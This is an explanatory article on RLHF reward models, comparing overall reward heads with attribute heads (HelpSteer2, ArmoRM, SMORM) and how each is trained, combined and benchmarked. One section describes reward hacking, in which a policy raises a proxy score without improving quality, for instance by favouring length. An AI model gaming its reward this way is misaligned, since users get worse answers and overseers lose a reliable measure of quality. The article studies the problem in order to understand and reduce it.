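# Does training on one overall reward score preserve quality on individual attributes?

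## What is an overall reward head, and what would it mean to preserve every attribute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for tasks such as giving advice, explaining, summarising and writing short poems, where nobody can write down a rule that separates good answers from bad ones. People compare or rate responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a score, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The score usually represents overall quality, but readers care about several attributes, such as whether a response is correct, coherent and not too long. Training can raise the overall score without necessarily improving each attribute, and scoring the attributes separately may not work any better.

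### From human judgements to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

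A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced. Most of the network, called the backbone, turns the prompt and response into a feature vector, which is typically a list of thousands of numbers. A small final layer, called a head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. An overall head gives one score for overall quality. An attribute head predicts the rating that people would give for one attribute. Several heads can share a backbone.

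*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a much-used dataset for training attribute heads. Annotators rated some 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the reward model returns a score for each attribute. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SMORM, a design in which an overall head and attribute heads share one backbone and are trained together.

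### How the overall head learns

The overall head normally learns from pairs. For one prompt an annotator sees two responses and picks the better, which leaves a chosen response and a rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model of preference turns the gap between their scores into a probability that a judge would choose the first:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

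The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(s_chosen − s_rejected).

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1, the probability is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would push strongly to reverse them. If the chosen response scored 4 points higher than the rejected one, the loss would be 0.02, and training could reduce it only slightly further.

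Only the gap between the two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The amount added can differ from prompt to prompt, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Attribute heads avoid this problem because they are trained by regression, with a loss equal to the squared difference between the predicted rating and the annotator's rating on a fixed scale.

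A pair also doesn't record why the annotator preferred one response. The record is the same whether they picked it because it was correct or because it was short. If longer responses happen to win more often in the data, the overall head can lower its loss by scoring length, and the formula doesn't distinguish this from scoring substance.

### How the score changes the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples a response and computes its advantage, which is how much higher its reward was than a second network predicted. PPO makes the words of that response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep each update small, it ignores any further gain once a word's probability has moved outside a narrow band around its old value.

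Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the predicting network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This division has side effects when the reward is a sum of several rewards.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy produces n responses and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy is not trained. Researchers like this method as an easy way to test a reward model, since they can select harder on the score by increasing n.

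All three move the distribution of responses away from the starting model's, and the size of this shift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the average of ln π(response) − ln π₀(response) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. PPO and GRPO runs commonly subtract a multiple of it as a penalty, to keep the policy close to a model that already writes sensibly.

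For best-of-n, the standard formula is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 16 responses therefore gives a KL of about 1.8, and reaching 5, the highest Zhang and colleagues went, takes 405 responses. These figures do not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a good measure for comparing runs of the same method but a poor one for comparing different methods.

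### Reward hacking, and the limits of a gold score

A reward model only approximates the judgements it was trained on. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the model's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to represent. Measuring reward hacking requires comparing the proxy score, which training optimises, with a gold score, which comes from a more trusted source and is not used in training.

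Gao and colleagues made this measurable by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies. The larger model's score, called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. It peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone by d = α/β. Larger proxies and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores, while fewer than about 2,000 pairs gave proxies barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far to optimise a policy given the number of comparisons used to train its reward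 model.

The fall in the gold score is more informative than its gap from the proxy score. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, only more slowly. A decline therefore means that the proxy differs from the gold score more systematically, or that the noise is not well-behaved. One such systematic difference would be an attribute that the proxy leaves out or rewards in the wrong direction.

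But a gold score is also a single number, and it usually comes from another reward model. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a large collection of pairwise preferences. If the gold score rises throughout training, that is decent evidence against reward hacking by that model's standard, but it doesn't show which attributes improved or whether one of them got worse.

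### Two things called an aggregate score

The literature uses "aggregate" or "overall" score for two different things. One is the output of an overall head, which is trained on people's verdicts on whole responses. The importance it gives to correctness or length is implicit in the network's weights, and nobody chose it or can read it off directly. The other is a weighted sum of the outputs of several attribute heads, each multiplied by a number someone chose.

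Wang and colleagues used a weighted sum as the reward for PPO:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

This aggregate gives no weight to complexity or verbosity. Its weights came from a search for the values that best distinguished chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, a test set for reward models, so they reflect that benchmark more than what users want. When the same team scored the same reward model on RewardBench, they gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity −0.4, so the two aggregates treat long answers differently even though they use the same heads.

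Overall score and attribute are not clearly separate in this dataset, because the annotation guidelines describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating". Across the dataset, helpfulness correlates at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and 0.06 with verbosity. A head that learned this overall judgement would learn something close to correctness and very little about any linear relationship with length. The ratings could still favor medium-length responses, since such a preference can produce a correlation near zero.

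### Three claims about preserving attributes

"Training on the overall score preserves the attributes" can mean at least three things, each asking for more than the one before.

- The average claim: the mean of the attribute scores goes up.
- The every-attribute claim: each attribute goes up, or at least none gets worse.
- The balance claim: the attributes end up in the proportions that the people concerned want.

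The gap between preserving attributes on average and preserving every attribute is larger than it may seem. As an example, we rate two invented responses to a factual question on the HelpSteer2 scales. Response A is short and correct, while Response B is long, fluent and mostly wrong.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.8 |
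| Response B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2.8 |

A policy that drifted from A to B would show no change in its average. Part of the problem is that complexity and verbosity are spectra, not merits, so a plain mean rewards wordiness. This also happens with real ratings, as in a yes-or-no question from the guidelines of Wang and colleagues. One response is the single word "No", rated 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and another is a full sentence, rated 3, 4, 4, 1 and 2. The sentence has the higher mean, 2.8 to 2.4, although it is rated less helpful. Zhang and colleagues use an unweighted mean as one way to turn attribute heads into a reward, and their theorem about the overall head also concerns that mean.

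Better weights help distinguish A from B, which the goodness formula scores at 7.6 and 3.9. But any fixed set of weights gives some different responses the same score. For example, a response rated 4 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence gets a goodness of 5.2, and so does one rated 1, 4 and 3. Helpful but incorrect answers are rare among annotated responses, given the correlation of 0.94. However, optimisation can move a policy towards responses that were rare in the data, so a correlation measured before training is weak reassurance about the policy's responses afterwards.

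For attributes that are spectra, "goes up" has to mean "moves towards the level people want", and someone has to specify that level before anyone can test the every-attribute claim. The balance claim is the most demanding of the three because it requires a standard from outside the ratings, and people differ on that standard. A policy might gain a full point in coherence and a tenth of a point in correctness, improving on both, and still be wrong for a pharmacist, who would prefer the larger gain in correctness. The balance claim can also hold when the every-attribute claim fails, since the pharmacist might accept slightly worse prose in exchange for fewer errors.

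### Four uses of attribute scores

Attribute scores enter this work at four different points, and Wang and colleagues happen to use them at all four.

1. To train the reward model. The annotators' ratings serve as targets for the attribute heads and so shape the backbone. In a joint model this can change the overall head too, even if the policy never receives an attribute score.
2. To compute the reward. The attribute heads' outputs go into a formula such as the goodness score, and the policy gets the resulting single number.
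3. To set the policy's objective. The attributes stay separate in the goal that the policy trains towards. In SteerLM, the method that Wang and colleagues develop, the policy learns to produce responses with stated attribute values, and they asked it for 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 on complexity and verbosity.
4. To evaluate the result. Someone measures each attribute in the finished policy's responses, preferably with instruments that played no part in training.

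Zhang and colleagues report that policies trained on the overall head of their joint model reach higher gold scores than policies trained on an ordinary overall head. This supports using attribute ratings to train a reward model, but a single gold score provides little evidence about whether every attribute improved.

In a sharper case, Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on a reward that gave correctness the largest weight. They measured helpfulness separately with MT Bench, a set of two-turn questions marked by a language model, and correctness with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test. After PPO, the MT Bench score had risen from 7.96 to 8.13, but the TruthfulQA score had fallen from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect that the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, in which case the drop may have more to do with the test's format than with the accuracy of the policy's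 ordinary answers. Either way, giving correctness a heavy weight in the reward did not raise the correctness score. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, raised both scores from the same starting point, to 8.04 and 0.63, using pairs that the team had sorted by helpfulness alone.

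## How are reward models trained to score several attributes?

An attribute head learns from responses rated on that attribute. The ratings can come from people, as in HelpSteer2, or from a language model, as in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a larger dataset rated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The reward model's developer must then decide how to combine the predicted ratings, because PPO, GRPO and best-of-n all need one number per response.

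### Where the ratings come from

Most HelpSteer2 prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that contained code or weren't in English, since their annotators were English speakers without programming expertise. They collected two responses to each remaining prompt, from different sources, and about 1,000 people in the United States rated them. At least three annotators rated each response, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped responses on which the annotators still differed by more than 2 points. In total, they discarded about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

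Annotators agreed much more on some attributes than on others. On a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the cleaned data scored 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. The average coherence rating was 3.6 out of 4, so most responses scored similarly on that attribute. A coherence head therefore has noisier targets than a correctness head, and less variation to learn from.

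For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It received four responses at a time, with a separate template for each attribute. On the instruction-following template, 1 means that the response is irrelevant and 5 that it meets every requirement. UltraFeedback also includes an overall score. The version that Zhang and colleagues used has about 240,000 rated responses, more than ten times as many as HelpSteer2.

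A large dataset doesn't make up for noisy labels. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a small Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback picked the better of two good answers less than 55% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. The same thing happened with HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons from Anthropic, so human labels can be noisy too. GPT-4's ratings also have a legal drawback, since model providers' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from the output.

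Pairwise comparisons are much easier to collect than ratings because an annotator makes one decision per pair and doesn't need to learn five rating scales. HH-RLHF has more than 160,000 comparisons, and Meta reported over a million for Llama 2. Researchers can also turn ratings into pairs by comparing totals, but they can't recover the ratings from the pairs. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that two responses rated 1 and 5 produce the same label as two rated 2 and 3.

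### The regression loss

Let f(x, y) be the backbone's feature vector for prompt x and response y, and wₖ the weights of the head for attribute k. If the annotated ratings are r₁ to r_K, the regression loss for one response is

loss = Σₖ (wₖ · f(x, y) − rₖ)²,

and training minimises its average over all the rated responses.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines include the one-word answer "No", rated 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. If the heads predicted 3.5, 3.5, 4, 0.5 and 1, the squared-error loss would be 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, with more than half coming from verbosity. The loss weights errors on verbosity and correctness equally, even if the developer later gives verbosity no weight in the reward.

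Wang and colleagues see an advantage in training the model to predict verbosity as a separate rating, because this should help it distinguish length from quality. If training updates the backbone, the ratings for every attribute help shape the features that all the heads use. If the developer freezes the backbone, the ratings affect only how each head uses the existing features.

### From several scores to one reward

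The simplest way to combine the attribute scores is to take their mean. Wang and colleagues instead tuned their weights on RewardBench, and published one set for each of their two reward models. (The paper prints the larger model's weight for helpfulness as "0, 3", evidently a slip for 0.3.)

| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
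| 70 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 340 billion parameters | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.33 |

An example from the annotation guidelines shows how much the choice matters. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. The response has 20 items, several of them near-repeats about over-the-counter creams, and it breaks off in the middle of a word. Using the annotators' ratings and the weights of the smaller model gives these scores:

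| Attribute | Rating | Contribution to the mean | Contribution to the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3 | 0.60 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 3 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| Coherence | 4 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 4 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Verbosity | 4 | 0.80 | −1.60 |
| Total | | 3.60 | 6.75 |

A mean of 3.6 out of 4 is very high for a list that the annotators found only mostly helpful and mostly correct. Nearly half of it comes from the scores for complexity, which reflects expert vocabulary, and verbosity, which reflects length. The weighted sum subtracts 1.6 points for verbosity but adds 2.2 for complexity, so the two together still raise the total. The negative weight on verbosity therefore discourages padding less than it appears to, since a response that scores one point higher on both attributes gains 0.15 points overall.

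The two formulas also rank responses differently. The answer "No" has a mean of 2.4, far below the eczema list's mean, but its weighted sum of 7.6 is higher than the list's.

Both formulas apply the same weights to every prompt, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues consider too rigid. Safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, but hardly at all when a user wants help with a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, therefore sets the weights separately for each prompt. They started from an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, froze it, and fitted 19 attribute heads to ratings from eight datasets. Since the frozen model's features never change, fitting the heads is ordinary linear regression and runs on a CPU.

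A small gating network then takes the features of the prompt, without the response, and outputs 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. In an invented example with two attributes, a refusal scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a full answer scores 0.3 and 0.8. On a dangerous prompt, the gate might give safety a weight of 0.8, and the refusal would win by 0.76 to 0.40. On a harmless prompt, it might give safety a weight of only 0.1, and the full answer would win by 0.75 to 0.27.

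Because the weights can't be negative, the gate has no way to subtract verbosity. Yet most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so any weighted sum of them would favour wordy responses. The team therefore adjusts each score before the gate's weights apply:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbosity.

Each λₖ is chosen so that the adjusted score r′ₖ has no rank correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. The final reward is Σₖ gₖ(x) · r′ₖ, where gₖ(x) is the gate's weight for attribute k. The correlation could return during policy training if the policy writes responses quite unlike those in UltraFeedback.

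The gate learns from chosen/rejected pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the backbone and attribute heads stay fixed. Preference data therefore determine how much each attribute counts, as they do for an overall head, but with ArmoRM anyone can look up the weights for a given prompt. Because the gate never receives the response, ArmoRM's reward for any one prompt is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and a policy can't shift the weights in its favour by changing its answer.

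The weights vary across prompts, so no single set describes the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, averages the 19 heads to get one overall direction, which its documentation calls an approximation. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for its starting model, but fitting the heads and the gate also used additional data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the gate.

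### Regression and Bradley–Terry training on the same data

Reward models trained on ratings had been hard to compare with those trained on pairwise preferences, because the two kinds had usually been trained on different prompts and responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare them fairly because the HelpSteer2 annotators provided both kinds of data. After rating the two responses to a prompt, they had to choose the better one and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The team dropped pairs with too much disagreement or no clear winner on average, which left 7,118 pairs.

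The strength of annotators' preferences correlates at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Preference pairs derived from the ratings would miss those preferences, and the team found in early experiments that such pairs made comparatively poor training data.

They then trained a series of reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model:

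| Training | RewardBench accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss scaled by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then ordinary Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The scaled loss multiplies the usual Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen response. With this scaling, Bradley–Terry training did about as well as regression. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded.

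Combining the methods worked best, but only with the scaled loss. Training the helpfulness model further with the ordinary loss lowered accuracy from 93.0 to 92.7. The team's best model reached 94.1 after they moved its weights a little further in the direction they had already changed from the helpfulness model.

Training on helpfulness alone, without the other four attributes, raised accuracy by 0.6 points and removed the need to choose weights. Leaving out the other attributes probably did little harm because the helpfulness ratings already reflect most of what the annotators thought about correctness. The extra attributes may still help with fine distinctions. On the part of RewardBench that compares good answers with excellent ones, the five-attribute model scored 85.5 and the helpfulness-only model scored 84.2. Differences of this size on a single benchmark are weak evidence in either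 direction.

The best model's output is clearly harder to interpret than a regression model's. It has one overall head and returns no attribute scores. Its rewards on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, while regression scores typically stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original rating scale.

### Predicting a distribution for each attribute

A head trained with squared error minimizes its error by predicting the average rating. If half of readers would rate a joke 0 and the other half 4, the best prediction is 2, a rating that no reader would give. Some reward models therefore predict the spread of the ratings.

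Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, keeps ArmoRM's frozen backbone and gating network but gives each attribute many small heads, one for each quantile. The head for the 90% quantile estimates the value that 90% of ratings fall below. If q is its prediction, r the actual rating and τ the quantile, the loss is

τ · |r − q| when r ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · |r − q| when r < q.

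At τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Training therefore raises the prediction until only a tenth of the ratings lie above it. For the joke, the low-quantile heads would end up predicting scores near 0 and the high-quantile heads scores near 4.

Dorka then combines the attributes by adding their quantiles, using the gate's weights. The result isn't a true mixture distribution, though he calls it one. Suppose a response is certain to get 0 for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and the gate weights them equally. Adding the quantiles puts the whole distribution at 2, whereas a true mixture would have one peak at 0 and another at 4. The combined distribution therefore still reflects disagreement among raters about a single attribute, but not conflict between attributes. Dorka trained a policy on a reward that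 gives more weight to the low end of this distribution, and reports that it produced fewer extremely bad responses.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, object that quantile heads can give contradictory estimates, such as an 80% quantile above the 90% one, and that their estimates are unstable at the extremes. Their own head uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. It starts with random noise, one number per attribute, and removes the noise step by step, guided by the features of the prompt and response. The team trains the head by adding noise to real ratings and having it predict that noise. Each run produces one plausible set of ratings, and many runs together show the distribution.

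This head was trained on ArmoRM's collection of about 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes. Each example has ratings for only some attributes, so the loss skips the rest. Because each run scores all the attributes together, the head could in principle show that people will find a response either thorough and helpful or long-winded and useless, with little in between. But it can learn this link only if the same examples have ratings for both attributes.

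To get a reward, the team averages over the runs and then over the attributes, so the attributes again have equal weights, as in the plain mean. They report that their model matches or beats ArmoRM and Dorka's model with the same data and backbone, and that its predictions have more separate peaks where human annotators disagreed more. How much disagreement such a model can learn depends on the data. HelpSteer2's cleaning, for instance, removed the responses on which annotators disagreed most.

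### The joint model: one backbone, two sets of heads

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used regression first and then Bradley–Terry training. SMORM, a model by Zhang and colleagues, combines both in one training process. They released the paper in July 2025, and the machine learning conference ICLR lists it for 2026.

The design came out of a practical problem. A developer could train an overall model and an attribute model separately and average their scores. That means running two large networks for every response, and the attribute model, which has less good data to learn from, drags the average down. With a shared backbone, a single pass produces every score. The training loss is a sum:

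loss = average over pairs of −ln σ(w_S · (f_chosen − f_rejected)) + average over rated responses of Σₖ (wₖ · f − rₖ)².

Here w_S denotes the weights of the overall head, and f is the feature vector of the response. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is the regression loss.

The attribute ratings do not appear in the first term, so they affect the overall head only through the backbone. Training adjusts the backbone to lower both terms, so the overall head uses features that must also predict correctness, verbosity and the other attributes. The attribute heads benefit in the same way from the more plentiful pairs. With a frozen backbone, as in ArmoRM, neither set of heads would affect the other.

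Adding the two terms without weights doesn't give them equal influence, because the size of a squared error depends on the rating scale. If the developer divided all the HelpSteer2 ratings by 4, so that they ran from 0 to 1, the second term would shrink to a sixteenth of its size and affect the backbone much less.

The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts and responses, which matters because few datasets have both. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the joint model on the UltraFeedback ratings and 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences. A smaller version used 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2. For their tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, they kept only the HelpSteer2 responses that also occurred among their pairs, so that any improvement would have to come from the ratings and not from extra text. A developer who has only ratings can make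 pairs from them and train the joint model on both.

After training, there are three ways to score a response:

- SMORM-F uses the overall head and ignores the attribute heads.
- SMORM-L takes the unweighted mean of the attribute heads.
- SMORM-M averages the scores of the overall head and the attribute heads.

SMORM-F uses attribute ratings to train the reward model but not to compute the reward. Zhang and colleagues support this mode with a theorem and policy-training experiments. SMORM-L has the weakness of any plain mean, and with HelpSteer2 ratings, a higher verbosity score raises the reward. For a comparison with much larger reward models, the team replaced the mean with a gating network like ArmoRM's, so the results reported for SMORM-L don't all use the same formula.

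SMORM-M averages the overall score with the mean attribute score, but the two can be on different scales. The overall head has no fixed range, while the attribute heads stay close to the range of the ratings. Suppose one response gets an overall score of 6 and an attribute mean of 2.5, and another gets 3 and 3.5. The first averages 4.25 and the second 3.25, so the first ranks higher despite its lower attribute mean. Unless the developer first puts the two scores on a common scale, whichever varies more will dominate the average.

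The result for helpfulness alone in *HelpSteer2-Preference* also suggests comparing the joint model with a control that has a single helpfulness head next to the overall head. This comparison would show how much of any benefit comes from having several attributes and how much from training on absolute ratings of any kind.

### What leading reward models use

Reward models with several attribute heads have not become the standard. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues described two dominant designs. One is an overall head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgement, sometimes with its reasoning, before giving a score. Both usually produce a single number. The models they tested against their own included Skywork-Reward, which outputs a score directly, and DeepSeek-GRM, which writes a judgement first. The comparison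 still included ArmoRM, more than two years after its release.

This section describes models whose developers publish their methods. Wang and colleagues complained in 2024 that the makers of most leading language models gave few details of their preference data, which makes it hard to know what reward models those companies use.

Some developers now also measure correctness outside the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on a family of NVIDIA models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) use a reward model's scores for general alignment and creative writing, but they check mathematics answers by rule and programming answers by running the code. For mathematics and programming, the correctness signal therefore no longer depends on how well a head has learned to predict a rater's judgments.

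## How can one check that an attribute score measures its attribute?

Rules and test runs can't show whether an explanation of a medical condition is correct and easy to follow. For responses like that, developers rely on attribute heads, and a head may not measure the attribute it's named after. A correctness head might predict annotators' ratings by recognising correct answers, but it might also use features that usually accompany them, such as a confident tone.

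### What RewardBench and RM-Bench test

RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the chosen response the higher score. The pairs fall into four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the overall score is the average accuracy across the four. Some papers add a fifth category of older test sets at half weight, which is why ArmoRM scores 89.0 in one paper and 90.8 in another.

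RewardBench tests whatever single number the reward model outputs. For a model with attribute heads, this is their mean or weighted sum, so accurate heads can make up for a faulty one. Testing each head separately wouldn't solve the problem, because the labels only record which response is better overall. If a developer replaced the correctness head with a copy of the overall head, the copy would score exactly as well as the overall head, without having learned anything about correctness in particular. A perfect verbosity head would score only 50% if the better response were longer half of the time.

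RM-Bench separates substance from style to some extent. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the two responses in a Normal pair have the same style but differ in key information. In an Easy pair the better response is also the more detailed one, and in a Hard pair the better response is concise and the worse one detailed. They compared nine published reward models, including these three:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench |
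|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 93.1 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 92.0 |

Skywork-Reward had the highest RewardBench score of the nine reward models, yet it picked the wrong response in more than half of the Hard pairs. Nemotron-4, the larger of the two HelpSteer2 reward models, did best on Hard pairs and worst on Easy ones. Its negative weight on verbosity may explain both results, since a length penalty favors the shorter response, which is the better one in Hard pairs but the worse one in Easy pairs. Normal pairs are therefore the better test of substance, and on those Nemotron-4 came second to last, just ahead of ArmoRM.

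### Newer benchmarks

More recent benchmarks still mostly test overall quality. In September 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tested their diffusion reward model on RewardBench v2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. These benchmarks cover chat, instruction following, mathematics, code, factuality and safety, and measure either pairwise accuracy or success at best-of-n selection. The model's reward is an average over its attributes, so these results don't measure the accuracy of any single attribute score.

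*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) presents MRMBench, which comes closer because it has a separate task for each dimension of preference. The easy version of the harmlessness task has two labels, harmful and harmless, and the hard version also separates severe harm from minor harm. Each task comes with data for training a probe, a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal features. MRMBench thus tests whether those features contain the information needed to recognise harm. A reward model could do well on this test and still score safety poorly, because the probe replaces the head that produces the safety score.

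### What joint training did to the attribute heads

Zhang and colleagues trained attribute heads in two ways, on ratings alone and jointly with an overall head, and took the plain mean of the heads as the score in both cases. Joint training helped in all four of their settings:

| Backbone and data | RewardBench, ratings alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings alone | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
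| Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 pairs and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |

The gains are large, but the starting points were low. Guessing gives 50% on both benchmarks, and several of the models trained on ratings alone scored barely higher.

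In the last setting, which shows the largest gains, nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench came from two categories. Accuracy rose from 71.8 to 94.4 on Chat and from 54.3 to 83.6 on Safety, but by only 1.7 points each on Chat-Hard and Reasoning. HelpSteer2 has no safety rating, so the 29-point gain on Safety is poor evidence that the heads now measure its five attributes better. The overall head also improved on Safety, from 64.9 when trained on pairs alone to 80.5. Joint training evidently produced better features for recognising preferred responses, which helped both sets of heads. A more direct test would be to compare each head's predictions with HelpSteer2's validation ratings, which cover about 5% of the dataset.

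The overall head's average across all four categories rose from 68.5 to 77.8 in the same setting. It also had the highest average in the other three settings, although it never led the best competing method by more than 1.5 points.

The 7-billion-parameter joint model scored 89.0 on RewardBench, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8. With about 3,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of at least half a point, so the claimed win is better described as a tie. Matching a model ten times as large is still impressive, but the joint model had two advantages. Besides the HelpSteer2 ratings that both models learned from, it learned from 40,000 preference pairs, and it used a gating network instead of the plain mean. An 8-billion-parameter version of the joint model tied with ArmoRM at 90.4, using about 20,000 rated responses to ArmoRM's 585,000.

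The same comparison lists Nemotron-4's average as 93.7, which is a misprint. The row has shifted by one column, so the overall score appears under Chat and the Reasoning score as the average. Wang and colleagues, who built the model, report 92.0 overall and 93.7 for Reasoning.

### When style outweighs correctness

Zhang and colleagues also looked into why attribute heads do poorly on RM-Bench. They split the difference between two responses' scores into a part due to substance and a part due to style:

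score gap = Σₖ wₖ · Δhₖ + w_complexity · Δh_complexity + w_verbosity · Δh_verbosity.

Here Δh is a head's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one, and the sum covers helpfulness, correctness and coherence. In a Normal pair, the two style terms should be close to zero. Suppose instead that the chosen response scores 0.3 higher on correctness, 0.2 higher on helpfulness and the same on coherence, but 0.4 lower on complexity and 0.3 lower on verbosity. With equal weights, the total is −0.2, so the rejected response is ranked higher even though the correctness head ranked the pair correctly.

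To see how often this might happen, the team measured the gaps on Normal pairs, in normalised units:

| Attribute | Ratings alone: mean gap | Ratings alone: variance | Joint: mean gap | Joint: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Correctness | 0.00 | 1.55 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Coherence | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Complexity | 0.17 | 1.29 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
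| Verbosity | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

With ratings alone, the style gaps averaged roughly zero but varied a lot from pair to pair. Complexity and verbosity made up 37% of the sum of the five variances. After joint training, their share was 10%, so style was much less likely to reverse a decision.

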